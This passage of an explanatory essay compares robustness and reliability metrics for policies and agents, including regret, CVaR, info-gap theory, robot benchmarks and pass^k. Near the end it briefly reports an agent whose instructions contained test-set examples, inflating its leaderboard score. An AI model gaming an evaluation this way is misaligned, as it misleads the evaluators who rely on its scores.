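| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 72% | 60% |
| C | 82% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 45% |

Policy A is excellent except on icy paths, B is mediocre everywhere, and C is in between. For now, we treat the highest of the three policies' results in each environment as the best available value. On ice, B is best at 60%, so A's regret is 40 points and C's is 15. In the other four environments, A is best, and regret is at most 23 points for B and 14 for C.

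| Figure | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80 | 71.4 | 74 | A |
| Worst case | 20 | 60 | 45 | B |
| 20% percentile | 95 | 72 | 81 | A |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 57.5 | 66 | 63 | B |
| Maximum regret (lower is better) | 40 | 23 | 15 | C |
| Share at or above 60% | 80% | 100% | 80% | B |
| Share at or above 80% | 80% | 0% | 80% | A and C |

Each policy is the best by at least one reasonable figure. The team cannot determine which policy to choose by collecting more data, because these figures measure different aspects of the same results. If a failed delivery does little harm and ice is no more common than the other conditions, the mean seems right, and A is the best choice. If the robots carry medicine and must go out in all weather, A's 20% on ice is probably unacceptable.

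The 20th percentile gives A a score of 95 because the icy environment makes up exactly 20% of the set, so its result is left out. A would get the same score if it failed every delivery on ice. At the 19th percentile, A's score drops to 20, its worst result. CVaR changes more gradually because it averages the bad results, while a percentile uses only the result at the cutoff. B ranks first when CVaR covers the worst 40% of environments. A ranks first when it covers the worst 60%, with a score of 70 against 69 for the other two.

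Changing the set can also change the ranking. If the team splits "icy" into three environments (black ice, packed snow and slush) and each policy's success rate is the same in all three, the means over the seven environments become 62.9% for A, 68.1% for B and 65.7% for C, so B replaces A in first place. The worst case and the maximum regret do not change, because copies of an environment add no new extremes. They do depend on whether the set includes the most extreme environment. Without the icy environment, A would rank first by every figure in the table, though tied with B and C at the 60% threshold and with C at the 80% threshold.

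Suppose there is one icy environment and the other four conditions are equally likely. A has the highest mean if the probability of ice is below about 34%, and B has the highest mean above that, so C never does. C has the lowest maximum regret because it avoids a large mistake with or without ice. A team with reasonable estimates of how often the paths freeze would therefore do better to use them than to minimize maximum regret.

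These calculations treat the success rates as exact. With a limited number of runs, the measured worst case tends to be too low, the reverse of the optimizer's curse. If a policy's true success rate is 80% in each of ten environments, and the team runs it 100 times in each, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 74% on average. Adding environments increases the error. The team can again correct it by reporting only new runs, this time from the environment that scored lowest.

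### How often the figures agree in practice

The example has policies whose advantages lie in different environments. Real options may differ less awkwardly. McPhail and colleagues compared ten of their eleven metrics on three water-planning problems, leaving out the share above a threshold:

- In southern Adelaide, Australia, they compared 72 plans for adding desalination plants, rainwater tanks and stormwater schemes, under 125 scenarios. The score was the share of years in which supply met demand.
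- At Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 rules for releasing water, under 28 climate scenarios. They scored the rules separately on preventing floods and on supplying irrigation.
- On the Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, they compared 11 flood-protection plans under 3,000 scenarios. They scored the plans on flood damage and on casualties.

For every two metrics, they counted the share of pairs of options that both ranked the same way. Agreement ranged from 6% to 100%.

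| Metrics compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and maximum regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Mean and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and maximum regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Maximum regret and shortfall below own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |
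| Mean and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

The mean, the worst case and the maximum regret usually gave similar rankings, except in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of 0% in their worst scenario, so they tied on the worst case but differed on other metrics. When a test set includes an environment so harsh that every policy fails, the worst case can't show which policy is better.

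The 6% is for irrigation at Lake Como. The "shortfall" metric adds up how far a policy falls below its own median in its worse half of scenarios. A policy that performs equally badly everywhere has no shortfall and gets a perfect score, which helps explain why this metric can almost reverse the ranking by regret.

McPhail and colleagues conclude that the third step, the summary, most affects whether two metrics agree. That is true of their ten metrics, but much of the disagreement comes from the two that measure the shape of the distribution, skewness and peakedness, and few evaluators would rank policies by peakedness. Among metrics that measure how well a policy performs, the choice of environments in the second step probably matters more, judging by the comparison between best and worst case.

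The choice of options to compare may also partly explain the high agreement. The 19 Lake Como rules came from an optimizer that looked for the best trade-offs between flooding and irrigation. A rule that keeps the lake low is likely to do better on flooding in nearly every scenario, and when it does, most metrics will agree. In the robot example, by contrast, the mean and the worst case disagree on all three pairs of policies, and the mean and the maximum regret agree only that C is better than B.

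A sensible first check is therefore whether one policy is at least as good as another in every environment. If so, none of the figures in the formula table can rank it below the other, although some may produce a tie. McPhail and colleagues say that this holds for every metric, but it can fail for a measure of variation. A policy that succeeds 90% and 70% of the time in two environments is better in both than one that succeeds 60% of the time in each, but its success rate has a higher variance.

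Even 95% agreement may not settle a decision. In Adelaide, the 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so the mean and the maximum regret ranked about 128 of those pairs differently. The planners need to know whether these include pairs of top-ranked plans.

### Arguments for and against thresholds

Measuring the share of environments where performance is above a threshold follows Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means looking for an option that meets one's requirements instead of the best possible one. McPhail and colleagues recommend a threshold metric when there is a requirement to meet. For example, a city's water supply has to meet demand, and a restoration project has to stay within its budget. The metric can also combine requirements that have no common scale. An evaluator can count the environments where a robot completes at least 90% of deliveries and never blocks a pavement for more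 than a minute, without deciding how many deliveries a blocked pavement is worth.

One objection is that the count discards most of the information. If the threshold is 60%, a success rate of 59% counts the same as 0%, so the result may depend heavily on the threshold. Policy B meets a 60% threshold in every environment and an 80% threshold in none, and all three policies tie at any threshold between 61% and 72%. An evaluator who sets the threshold after seeing the results can often choose the winner.

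In *Tough Enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad discuss two deeper challenges to the rule of choosing an option that does acceptably well across many possible futures. The first is that the rule's appeal may come from probabilities that its users say they do not have. People often use thresholds because they cannot assign probabilities to the scenarios, but counting scenarios weights them equally, and we have seen that splitting one environment into three changes the weights. McPhail and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 guidance that using robustness metrics generally means treating the scenarios as a distribution and making implicit assumptions about probability.

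The second challenge is to explain why a decision maker who cares about robustness should settle for a good enough result when they could maximize a figure that takes robustness into account, such as CVaR. Settling makes sense when there is a real requirement, such as a city's need for water, because water beyond that need is worth little. It is harder to see why a delivery company should be indifferent between 61% and 95%.

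Mogensen and Thorstad also look for a justification in voting theory. Counting the environments where a policy is acceptable resembles approval voting, in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The comparison is fair if the environments are like voters with equal claims, but it seems less apt if they are possible states of the world, only one of which will turn out to be real.

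Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by fixing the threshold before the test, based on what the users need. They can also plot the share of environments in which the policy meets each possible threshold. The area under that curve is the mean score, the threshold where it first drops below 100% is the worst-case score, and readers can also find the percentiles on it. The curve doesn't show the maximum regret, because that depends on how the other policies did in each environment.

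### Benchmarks for learned robot policies

Experiments with learned policies show the same conflict between average and worst-case scores. Zouitine and colleagues trained simulated robots with five methods on five tasks, using ten random seeds, and tested them over grids of three parameters. The methods were:

- TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained only in the reference environment.
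- Domain randomization, which draws new parameters from the plausible set for each training episode.
- RARL, which trains the policy against an adversary that pushes the robot with external forces.
- NR-MDP, which trains it against an adversary that interferes with its actions.
- M2TD3, which trains it against an adversary that picks the parameters from the plausible set.

The researchers rescaled the scores so that TD3 always gets 0 and M2TD3 always gets 1. A score of 0.5 therefore means half of M2TD3's improvement over TD3. The averages over the five tasks, with the reported spreads, were:

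| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.60 | 0.00 ± 0.68 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 1.01 | 1.00 ± 0.59 |

Domain randomization had the best average score, and M2TD3 had the best worst-case score. RARL did better than TD3 in the worst case but worse on average, so a robot trained with RARL may be safer in the harshest environment but less useful in most of the others. Each column is scaled separately, relative to TD3 and M2TD3 on that measure, so M2TD3's score of 1 in both columns does not mean that it did equally well on both measures.

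The overall worst-case ranking is uncertain because the spreads are so large. M2TD3 and domain randomization differ by 0.48, less than half of either method's spread. Most of the uncertainty comes from one task, in which a humanoid has to stand up. The results are much clearer on the four-legged Ant robot, where M2TD3 scored 1.0 ± 0.27 in the worst case and domain randomization scored 0.06 ± 0.16. Their average scores were 1.0 ± 0.11 and 1.65 ± 0.05, respectively. The conflict between the worst-case and average rankings therefore looks real for at least this robot.

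Domain randomization and M2TD3 also had an advantage because they trained on the same ranges that the test used. The results do not show how either would perform outside those ranges.

The 2024 benchmark changes physical parameters and forces. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of disturbance and has more than sixty tasks, including some with robot arms, humanoids and teams of agents. An evaluator can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random or adversarial and occur at every step or only occasionally. It can also be a lasting change to the robot's body or surroundings.

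Test results also depend on whether the disturbance was present during training or appeared only afterwards. Gu and colleagues tested both cases by adding random noise to the observations or actions of HalfCheetah policies trained with two standard algorithms. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the policies had been trained without it. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which disturbances the policy was trained with.

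In another experiment, a language model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and chose false observations to feed to the Ant robot. These reduced performance more than uniform random noise did. Random sampling of the plausible set can miss the most harmful disturbances, and a search for bad cases may find them. But the result then depends on how good the search is, so a policy may look robust because the search missed the disturbances that would make it fail.

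Gu and colleagues usually report performance in the deployment environment, with its disturbances, instead of a summary over many environments. This avoids having to choose a summary, but the score describes only the disturbance that the evaluator chose.

### Why rectangular sets give pessimistic scores

The shape of the plausible set can also make worst-case scores too low. Planners that compute robust policies usually require a rectangular set. For each state s and action a, the designer lists the possible transition probabilities, 𝒫(s, a), and the set contains every combination of entries from these lists. In symbols, a model P belongs to the set if P(· | s, a) is in 𝒫(s, a) for every s and a.

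As Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) explain in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the reason for this structure is computational. Finding the best worst-case policy for an arbitrary set is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. With a rectangular set, the planner can find the worst transition probabilities for one state and action at a time:

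V(s) = maxₐ min_p Σ p(s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where p ranges over 𝒫(s, a)

The drawback of a rectangular set is that every transition can be at its worst at once. Suppose one of the ten segments on the robot's route A is damaged, but nobody knows which. The slip rate is 0.10 on the damaged segment and 0.01 on the other nine. Whichever segment is damaged, the robot succeeds with probability 0.99⁹ × 0.90, or 82.2%. A rectangular set allows each segment's slip rate to be anything from 0.01 to 0.10, regardless of the others. In its worst case all ten segments are damaged, and the robot succeeds with probability 0.90¹⁰, or only 34.9%.

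This can lead to the wrong choice. If the three segments of route B each have a known slip rate of 0.08, B succeeds 77.9% of the time. A planner with a rectangular set would choose B, even though route A is better in every environment that could occur.

The parameter ranges in the 2024 robot benchmark are not rectangular, because a robot with a heavy torso has a heavy torso in every state. A policy can therefore score differently in the worst fixed environment than against an adversary that changes the environment at every step. Zouitine and colleagues also tested each RARL and NR-MDP policy against the adversary it had trained with. NR-MDP scored higher on four of the five tasks, including HalfCheetah, where it scored 10,990 and RARL scored −74, but RARL had the better worst case in the fixed environments on all five tasks. The researchers warn against comparing the two methods' scores from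 the adversarial test, because the methods trained on different plausible sets.

### Percentile and soft-robust criteria

One way to reduce the pessimism is to ignore the least likely models. In this approach, the designer starts with a probability distribution over models, based on the data and some prior assumptions. The percentile criterion then looks for the policy π with the highest guaranteed value y:

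maximize y such that Pr[value of π ≥ y] ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the policy earns at least y in 95% of the possible models, weighted by their probability. Here y is the α-percentile from the formula table, calculated over models instead of a list of test environments.

The percentile criterion is also NP-hard to optimize. Designers often instead build a rectangular set that contains the true model with probability 1 − δ and plan for its worst case. They divide δ by the number of state-action pairs so that the sets for all the pairs are right at once, which makes the overall set very large. With 50 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, the set for each of the 250 pairs must contain the true probabilities with 99.98% confidence.

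They are also larger than necessary because they protect every policy against every error, including errors that would not lower its value. Lobo and colleagues give an example with one action and three outcomes, where two outcomes have a reward of 0.25 and the third has a reward of −1. The third outcome has an average probability of about 0.05. The worst model in an 80% set raises this to 0.18, which gives a guaranteed return of 0.025. The 20th percentile of the return is much higher. Lobo and colleagues report it as 0.17, although calculating it from their stated distribution gives about 0.15.

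For each state and action, their own method calculates the return under many sampled models and takes a low percentile, without building a set in advance. This excludes only the models that would make a difference to the return. They prove that with large amounts of data, the usual sets extend further in at least one direction than the ones their method implies, and that the ratio grows with the number of states. At 95% confidence, their formula gives a ratio of about 1.9 for 5 states and 5.0 for 50. Their method still works state by state, so it is equivalent to planning with a smaller rectangular set, which reduces the pessimism but does not remove its cause.

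Soft-robust criteria go further and replace the worst model with an average over models, sometimes with extra weight on the bad ones. The method from the previous section that averaged values across models is of this kind. Lobo and colleagues compared the approaches by the return that each policy guaranteed in 95% of the test models:

| Method | River swimming | Inventory | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|
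| Percentile in each state | 68.5 | 458.0 | −4,577 |
| Rectangular set, unweighted | 67.3 | 369.7 | −6,013 |
| Rectangular set, weights fitted to shrink it | 67.9 | 454.1 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust | 61.8 | 460.6 | −6,933 |

The percentile method did clearly better on pest control. On river swimming, its lead over the rectangular sets was well within the margin of error. The soft-robust policy was slightly better on inventory and the worst of the four on the other two problems, as one would expect of a method that puts less emphasis on bad models.

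As in the earlier soft-robust experiment, the test models came from the same distribution as the models used for planning, so these guarantees hold only if that distribution is right.

### Finding the best attainable value

Calculating maximum regret also requires the best attainable value in each environment. In the three-policy example, this was the best value among the three policies. McPhail and colleagues similarly calculate regret against the best of the options under comparison. This is practical, but the result depends on which options are compared.

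Suppose the team adds a policy D that succeeds 75% of the time on ice and 50% of the time elsewhere. The regrets on ice become 55 points for A, 15 for B and 30 for C. The maximum regrets are now 55, 23 and 30, so B replaces C as the best choice. Nobody would choose D, which has a maximum regret of 45, but adding it changes the ranking of the others. Critics of the regret criterion often see this as irrational. A defender could reply that testing D showed the team that 75% is possible on ice, and that C is therefore further from the best than it seemed.

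On that view, the evaluator should look for the best attainable value directly. AIProbe, a tool for testing autonomous agents, approximates this value by differential testing, which compares two programs' results on the same task. It generates environments and tasks, then runs a search-based planner, independent of the agent, on each task. If the planner solves a task that the agent fails, the agent is at fault. If both fail, the task may be impossible, and it would be unfair to count the failure against the agent.

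A planner that searches only part of the possibilities may miss the best solution, so subtracting the agent's value from the planner's gives a lower bound on the regret. This bound is negative if the agent does better than the planner. The planner also needs a simulator or model to search, which may contain the evaluator's mistakes about the environment.

The planner may also have an advantage that no deployed policy could have, because it can use the fact that the paths are icy when it solves the icy environment. The robot has to leave the depot without information about which of the five conditions it will meet. If it cannot detect ice before it slips, perhaps no single policy can achieve both 95% on dry paths and 75% on ice. Part of the robot's regret then comes from missing information, and a better sensor might reduce that regret more than a better policy would.

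## Measuring how much model error a system can take

To score a policy over a plausible set, an evaluator decides how wrong the model could be and then calculates how well the policy performs. The evaluator can instead fix the performance that users require and find the smallest model error that brings the policy below it. Evaluators usually don't know how large the real error is, and this second method doesn't require them to estimate it.

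### Info-gap robustness

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim based a theory of decision-making, called info-gap theory, on this idea. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2016), he defines robustness with a formula for losses. For rewards, it becomes:

ĥ(π, c) = max { h ≥ 0 : V(π, q) ≥ c for every q in Q(h) }

Here q stands for the uncertain quantities, such as slip rates, V(π, q) is the value of policy π if they equal q, and c is the value that users require. Q(h) contains every q within a distance h of the estimate. The robustness ĥ is the furthest the estimate can be off, in any direction, with the policy still meeting the requirement. If the policy misses the requirement even when the estimate is right, its robustness is zero.

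Suppose the delivery robot has to complete 80% of its deliveries. Route A, with ten segments, meets this requirement if its slip rate per segment is at most 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or 0.0221. Route B, with three segments, meets it if the rate is at most 1 − 0.8^(1/3), or 0.0717. The decision model's estimates are 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, so A tolerates an error of 0.0121 and B an error of 0.0317. B is more robust by this absolute measure. But A's slip rate can rise to 2.2 times its estimate and B's to only 1.8 times, so A is more robust if we measure errors as a proportion of the estimate.

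The better measure depends on what might go wrong. If rain adds 0.015 to the slip rate of every segment, A succeeds 77.6% of the time and B 84.4%, so only B meets the requirement. If worn tyres double every slip rate, A succeeds 81.7% of the time and B 77.9%, so only A meets it.

The team could instead compare each margin with the standard error of the estimate. If both slip rates come from 1,000 observed segment crossings, A's margin is 3.8 standard errors and B's is 5.1. With 4,000 crossings on A, its margin would be 7.7 standard errors. This scale has a clear meaning, but it covers only errors from limited data, not a change in the weather since the team collected the data.

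Sprenger raised the same problem in 2011, writing that the choice of metric is likely to affect the outcome and that the literature often does not discuss this choice. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) reproduces the passage.

The required performance matters too:

| Required success rate | Error A tolerates | Error B tolerates | A's limit ÷ estimate | B's limit ÷ estimate |
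|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.0027 | 0.0017 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| 85% | 0.0061 | 0.0127 | 1.61 | 1.32 |
| 80% | 0.0121 | 0.0317 | 2.21 | 1.79 |
| 70% | 0.0250 | 0.0721 | 3.50 | 2.80 |

In absolute terms, A tolerates the larger error if the requirement is above about 87.6%, and B does if it is lower. In relative terms, A tolerates the larger error whatever the requirement. Robustness falls as the requirement rises and reaches zero when the requirement equals the predicted performance. If the team required the 90.4% that the model predicts for A, any increase in the slip rate would make A miss it.

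Ben-Haim and his critics disagree about whether this is a new criterion or a form of worst-case analysis. Ben-Haim (2010) argues that the two can recommend different decisions. In the earlier robust planning example, B had the better worst case when each real slip rate could be up to 0.01 above its estimate, but A tolerates the larger error if the requirement is 88%. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich (2022) proves in *Review 2-2022* that the info-gap formula is still a worst-case model, in which the decision maker maximizes h subject to a requirement that must hold throughout Q(h). Both claims are correct. The practical difference is that the evaluator has to supply a size of error for the usual worst-case score and a required performance for the info-gap score.

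### Stability margins in control engineering

Control engineers used similar measures long before info-gap theory. Suppose the robot corrects its steering at every step, and its model predicts that each correction will halve its distance from the middle of the path. If the wheels respond g times as strongly as predicted, each step multiplies the distance by 1 − 0.5g. The distance shrinks as long as this factor is between −1 and 1, so g can be anything between 0 and 4. Above 4, each correction overshoots the middle and leaves the robot farther from it than before.

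The limit of 4 is the robot's gain margin, the factor by which the strength of a system's response can increase before the system becomes unstable. For a standard feedback loop, the formula is:

gain margin = 1 / |L(ω₁₈₀)|

L describes how one pass around the loop changes a signal, and ω₁₈₀ is the frequency at which the signal comes back inverted. In the example, the signal comes back at a quarter of its original size, so the response can quadruple before the oscillation sustains itself.

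The gain margin covers errors in only one factor. The stability radius covers errors in any of the coefficients:

r(M) = min { ‖Δ‖ : M + Δ is unstable }

The matrix M turns the system's present state into its next one, Δ is an error in M, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of that error. The stability radius is the size of the smallest Δ, among all possible errors in M, that makes the system unstable.

A system can have a large margin for one factor and still have a tiny stability radius. Suppose the robot's model has two quantities, its offset from the path and the error in its heading. Both halve at every step, and the heading error also adds ten times its own size to the next offset. If we multiply all these coefficients by a common factor, the system stays stable until the factor reaches 2. But the designers set the coefficient for the offset's effect on the next heading error to zero. If that coefficient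 is actually 0.025, the system is already at the edge of instability, so the stability radius is at most 0.025.

Sniedovich considers info-gap robustness a reinvention of the stability radius that replaces "stable" with "meets the requirement". Testing against the requirement is often more useful to an evaluator, because stability only means that disturbances die out, and a stable robot can still deliver late or take the wrong route.

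### Finding the breaking point without a formula

For most systems, no formula links the model error to the success rate. The simplest alternative is to change one parameter of a simulator in small steps until the policy misses the requirement. The breaking point found this way is only as precise as the estimated success rates. Near A's breaking point, the success rate falls by about 0.8 percentage points for every 0.001 that the slip rate rises. With 100 runs at each setting, the success rate's standard error of 4 points corresponds to an error of about 0.005 in the slip rate, compared with A's margin of 0.0121. With 10,000 runs, the error in the slip rate shrinks to about 0.0005.

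Varying one parameter at a time can also make a system look much more robust than it is. If nine of the ten segments on route A have the predicted slip rate, the tenth segment's slip rate can reach 0.124 before the success rate falls below 80%. A team that tested each segment separately would therefore report a tolerated error of 0.114. The tolerated error is only 0.0121 when the error affects all ten segments together.

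To account for combined errors, the evaluator can search for the nearest failure, which is the smallest combination of errors that breaks the requirement. Unless the search is exhaustive, the size of the smallest combination it finds is only an upper bound on the robustness.

### Mapping the tolerable disturbances

A third approach is to map all the disturbances that a system tolerates, including those beyond the first failure. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, did this for an aircraft system and a driving system. They define the tolerable region as:

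S = { ε : average cost under disturbance ε < c }

The robustness score is the share of the tested range that lies in S. The researchers measured the average cost at a limited number of disturbances and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the average cost between those points and how uncertain each prediction is. They counted a disturbance as tolerable only if the fitted model gave at least a 90% probability that the average cost was below the limit.

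The aircraft system warns pilots about to land that vehicles may be on the runway. A detector finds possible objects in camera images, and a tracker decides which are real and follows them. Deglurkar and colleagues varied the brightness of the images across 11 levels, with 15 sampled landing scenarios at each, and compared four trackers. The baseline counts how often the detector finds an object and ignores the detector's confidence. The naive tracker uses the confidence in each image separately, while the regression and histogram trackers use the mean and variance of recent confidence values.

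The table shows the share of brightness changes that each tracker tolerated, followed by its cost without any change in brackets:

| Tracker | Missed objects (limit 0.45) | False tracks (limit 0.11) | Position error (limit 0.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.7% (0.217) | 79.8% (0.048) | 0% (0.395) |
| Naive | 21.8% (0.286) | 0% (0.032) | 31.5% (0.379) |
| Regression | 77.4% (0.227) | 55.6% (0.075) | 21.8% (0.398) |
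| Histogram | 82.3% (0.204) | 16.9% (0.079) | 18.5% (0.395) |

The baseline was the most robust on missed objects and false tracks, but the least robust on position error. The histogram tracker missed the fewest objects in unchanged images but tolerated fewer brightness changes than the baseline. To produce a single robustness ranking, a team would have to decide which kind of mistake matters most.

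Some of the figures are hard to interpret. The naive tracker has a score of 0% on false tracks, but it stays well below the limit in unchanged images, so it must tolerate at least those. The fitted model was probably too uncertain to count any brightness level as tolerable. On position error, the regression and histogram trackers miss the requirement in unchanged images but meet it at some other brightness levels, so their info-gap robustness would be zero even though they tolerate about a fifth of the tested range.

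The driving system predicts the path of the nearest road user and plans the car's own path around it. Deglurkar and colleagues disturbed the acceleration and steering rate in the last recorded step of that road user's movement. They tested 35 combinations of these disturbances on 12,452 data points from real driving in Boston and Singapore, which took about 15 minutes per combination. One penalty combined several aspects of driving, such as making progress and keeping to the lane. A separate safety penalty depended only on how close the car came to others. They measured both relative to the penalties of a system that was given the road user's actual future path.

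Planners that kept to the lane when the prediction was uncertain tolerated 100% of the tested range of disturbances when judged by the combined cost, but 0% when judged by the safety cost, because they failed the safety requirement even without a disturbance. The planner that did best on safety kept further away from the other road user when the prediction was uncertain, and it tolerated only 7.3% of the range. The 100% score doesn't show how large a disturbance would make the lane-keeping planners fail on the combined cost, because the tested range didn't include one that large.

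The study treats each decision as a separate calculation, so a bad decision does not change the system's next input. Errors that build up over many steps might cause the system to fail sooner.

### The objection that the search is only local

Sniedovich has criticized info-gap theory since 2006, including in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012). His main objection is that the calculation begins at an estimate and stops at the first failure. Ben-Haim recommends the method for severe uncertainty, where the estimate may be little better than a guess and nobody can assign probabilities. Under those conditions there is no reason to believe the true value is near the estimate, and the calculation does not show how the policy performs farther from the estimate.

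For example, suppose the estimated friction of the ground is 0.4 and the true value could be from 0.1 to 4.0. Policy X fails only between 0.45 and 0.50, while policy Y works only between 0.2 and 0.6. X first fails 0.05 away from the estimate and Y 0.2 away, so Y has four times the info-gap robustness. But X works in about 99% of the possible range and Y in about 10%. Y is the better choice if the true value is probably close to the estimate, but that is a judgement about likelihood, which info-gap theory is supposed to avoid.

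Ben-Haim replied in 2010 that an info-gap model is not a local analysis, because it contains a whole family of sets that usually grows without limit. This does not answer the objection, because the robustness score depends only on where the first failure occurs, however far the sets extend. He seems right, though, to deny that the method assumes the estimate is correct, since its purpose is to find out how wrong the estimate can be.

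Ben-Haim's stronger defence is a group of results he calls proxy theorems. These give conditions under which a more robust decision is also more likely to meet the requirement, even though nobody knows the probabilities. He acknowledges that when the conditions do not hold, ranking decisions by robustness can give a different order from ranking them by probability of success. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), which directly follows Sniedovich's article in the same issue, he claims only that robust decisions are sometimes good bets.

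Suppose two policies depend on the same friction value and both do worse as it falls. The first meets the requirement when friction is above 0.25, and the second only when it is above 0.30. The first policy then meets the requirement at every friction value where the second does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution of friction values. This does not apply to routes A and B, because their slip rates are separate quantities.

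The metric is also useful when independent evidence limits the error. Sniedovich accepts the stability radius as a measure of robustness to small changes around a nominal value. If repeated measurements show that the slip rate on route A stays below 0.02, which is under the breaking point of 0.0221, the robot will meet its requirement, provided the rest of the model is right. The operator can also monitor the slip rate and withdraw the robot if it approaches the limit. A map of failures can direct further testing even if nobody knows how likely each failure is. In the driving study, the tolerable regions for the combined cost lay mostly on one side of the steering range. The researchers investigated and found that the path predictor performed worse on the other side, perhaps because of its training data.

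None of these uses covers an error that the evaluator cannot express as a change in the model, such as the ambulances missing from the driving simulator. For problems too uncertain to model realistically, *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?* (Smithson and Ben-Haim, 2015) suggests adaptability as a substitute for calculated robustness. It recommends keeping several options open and favouring actions that have observable results and can be changed once under way. The ability to stop safely and turn back gives a delivery robot some protection against an obstacle that nobody thought to include, but it does not change the robot's breaking point on the slip rate.

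## Measuring reliability over repeated runs, faults and rewordings

The robustness measures described so far all start from a system's average performance in each environment. Two systems with the same average can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose agent X always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and fails the other 20, while agent Y solves each task with probability 0.8 on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. Both have an average success rate of 80%. If each agent attempts every task five times, X will succeed all five times on 80% of the tasks, but Y will do so on only about 33% (0.8⁵) on average.

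Evaluators of language-model agents use two figures to describe this difference. Both depend on p, the agent's success rate on a single task, and on the number of runs, k:

- pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is pᵏ, averaged over the tasks.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, averaged over the tasks.

| Runs (k) | X, pass^k | Y, pass^k | X, pass@k | Y, pass@k |
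|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% | 80% | over 99.9% |

X and Y are the two extremes. For any agent with an average success rate of a, pass^k lies between aᵏ and a.

Which agent is more useful depends on how people use it. A programmer who can test each result and try again should prefer Y. A customer who makes one request and can't check the answer has a 20% chance of failure with either agent, if all the tasks are equally common. X still has an advantage for the company that runs it. It fails on the same tasks every time, so the company can find them in testing and give them to a person. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all k runs succeed.

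When there are only a few runs per task, raising the observed success rate to the power k tends to overestimate pass^k. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, the observed rate is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. But only six of the ten possible pairs of runs consist of two successes, so the unbiased estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, which is often false for a group of agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

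Reinforcement learning researchers first studied variation between training runs. The same algorithm trained twice with different random seeds may produce policies that perform very differently. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) proposed measures of this spread and of the worst results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed that comparisons based on a handful of training runs can easily mislead. The large spreads in the robot benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues are also between training runs. This variation matters to someone choosing a training method, but someone using a finished agent has a single trained policy and needs to know how much its results vary from one use to the next.

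### Tau-bench and its faulty tasks

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) credits pass^k to tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, who might want to move to an earlier flight. It can look up and change records with the tools it is given, and must follow a set of company policies. At the end, software compares the database with the correct final state, and the agent succeeds only if they match.

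This check strictly tests the outcome, but not how the agent reached it. An agent that changes the right flight without verifying the customer's identity can still pass. Pan and colleagues would count that as a failure, because their definition of failure includes policy violations and other unacceptable processes.

The answer key can also be wrong. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a project that runs agents on standard tests. According to its *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known faults, such as incorrect answers, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. The best average success rate among the 13 agents listed there is 58.8%. In a similar table of 13 agents for the 26 tasks without known faults, the best is 83.1%.

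If the answer key is wrong and the agent does the right thing five times, the software records five failures. The success rate and pass^5 both fall, but the agent looks perfectly consistent. It also looks overconfident if it said it had succeeded.

Test-set leaks cause the opposite error, inflating an agent's scores. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test set.

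### Measuring consistency

The most detailed set of reliability measures for agents comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They define twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

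Consistency covers outcomes, actions and resources. For outcomes, the evaluator runs each task K times and records the share of successes, p̂:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With five runs, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

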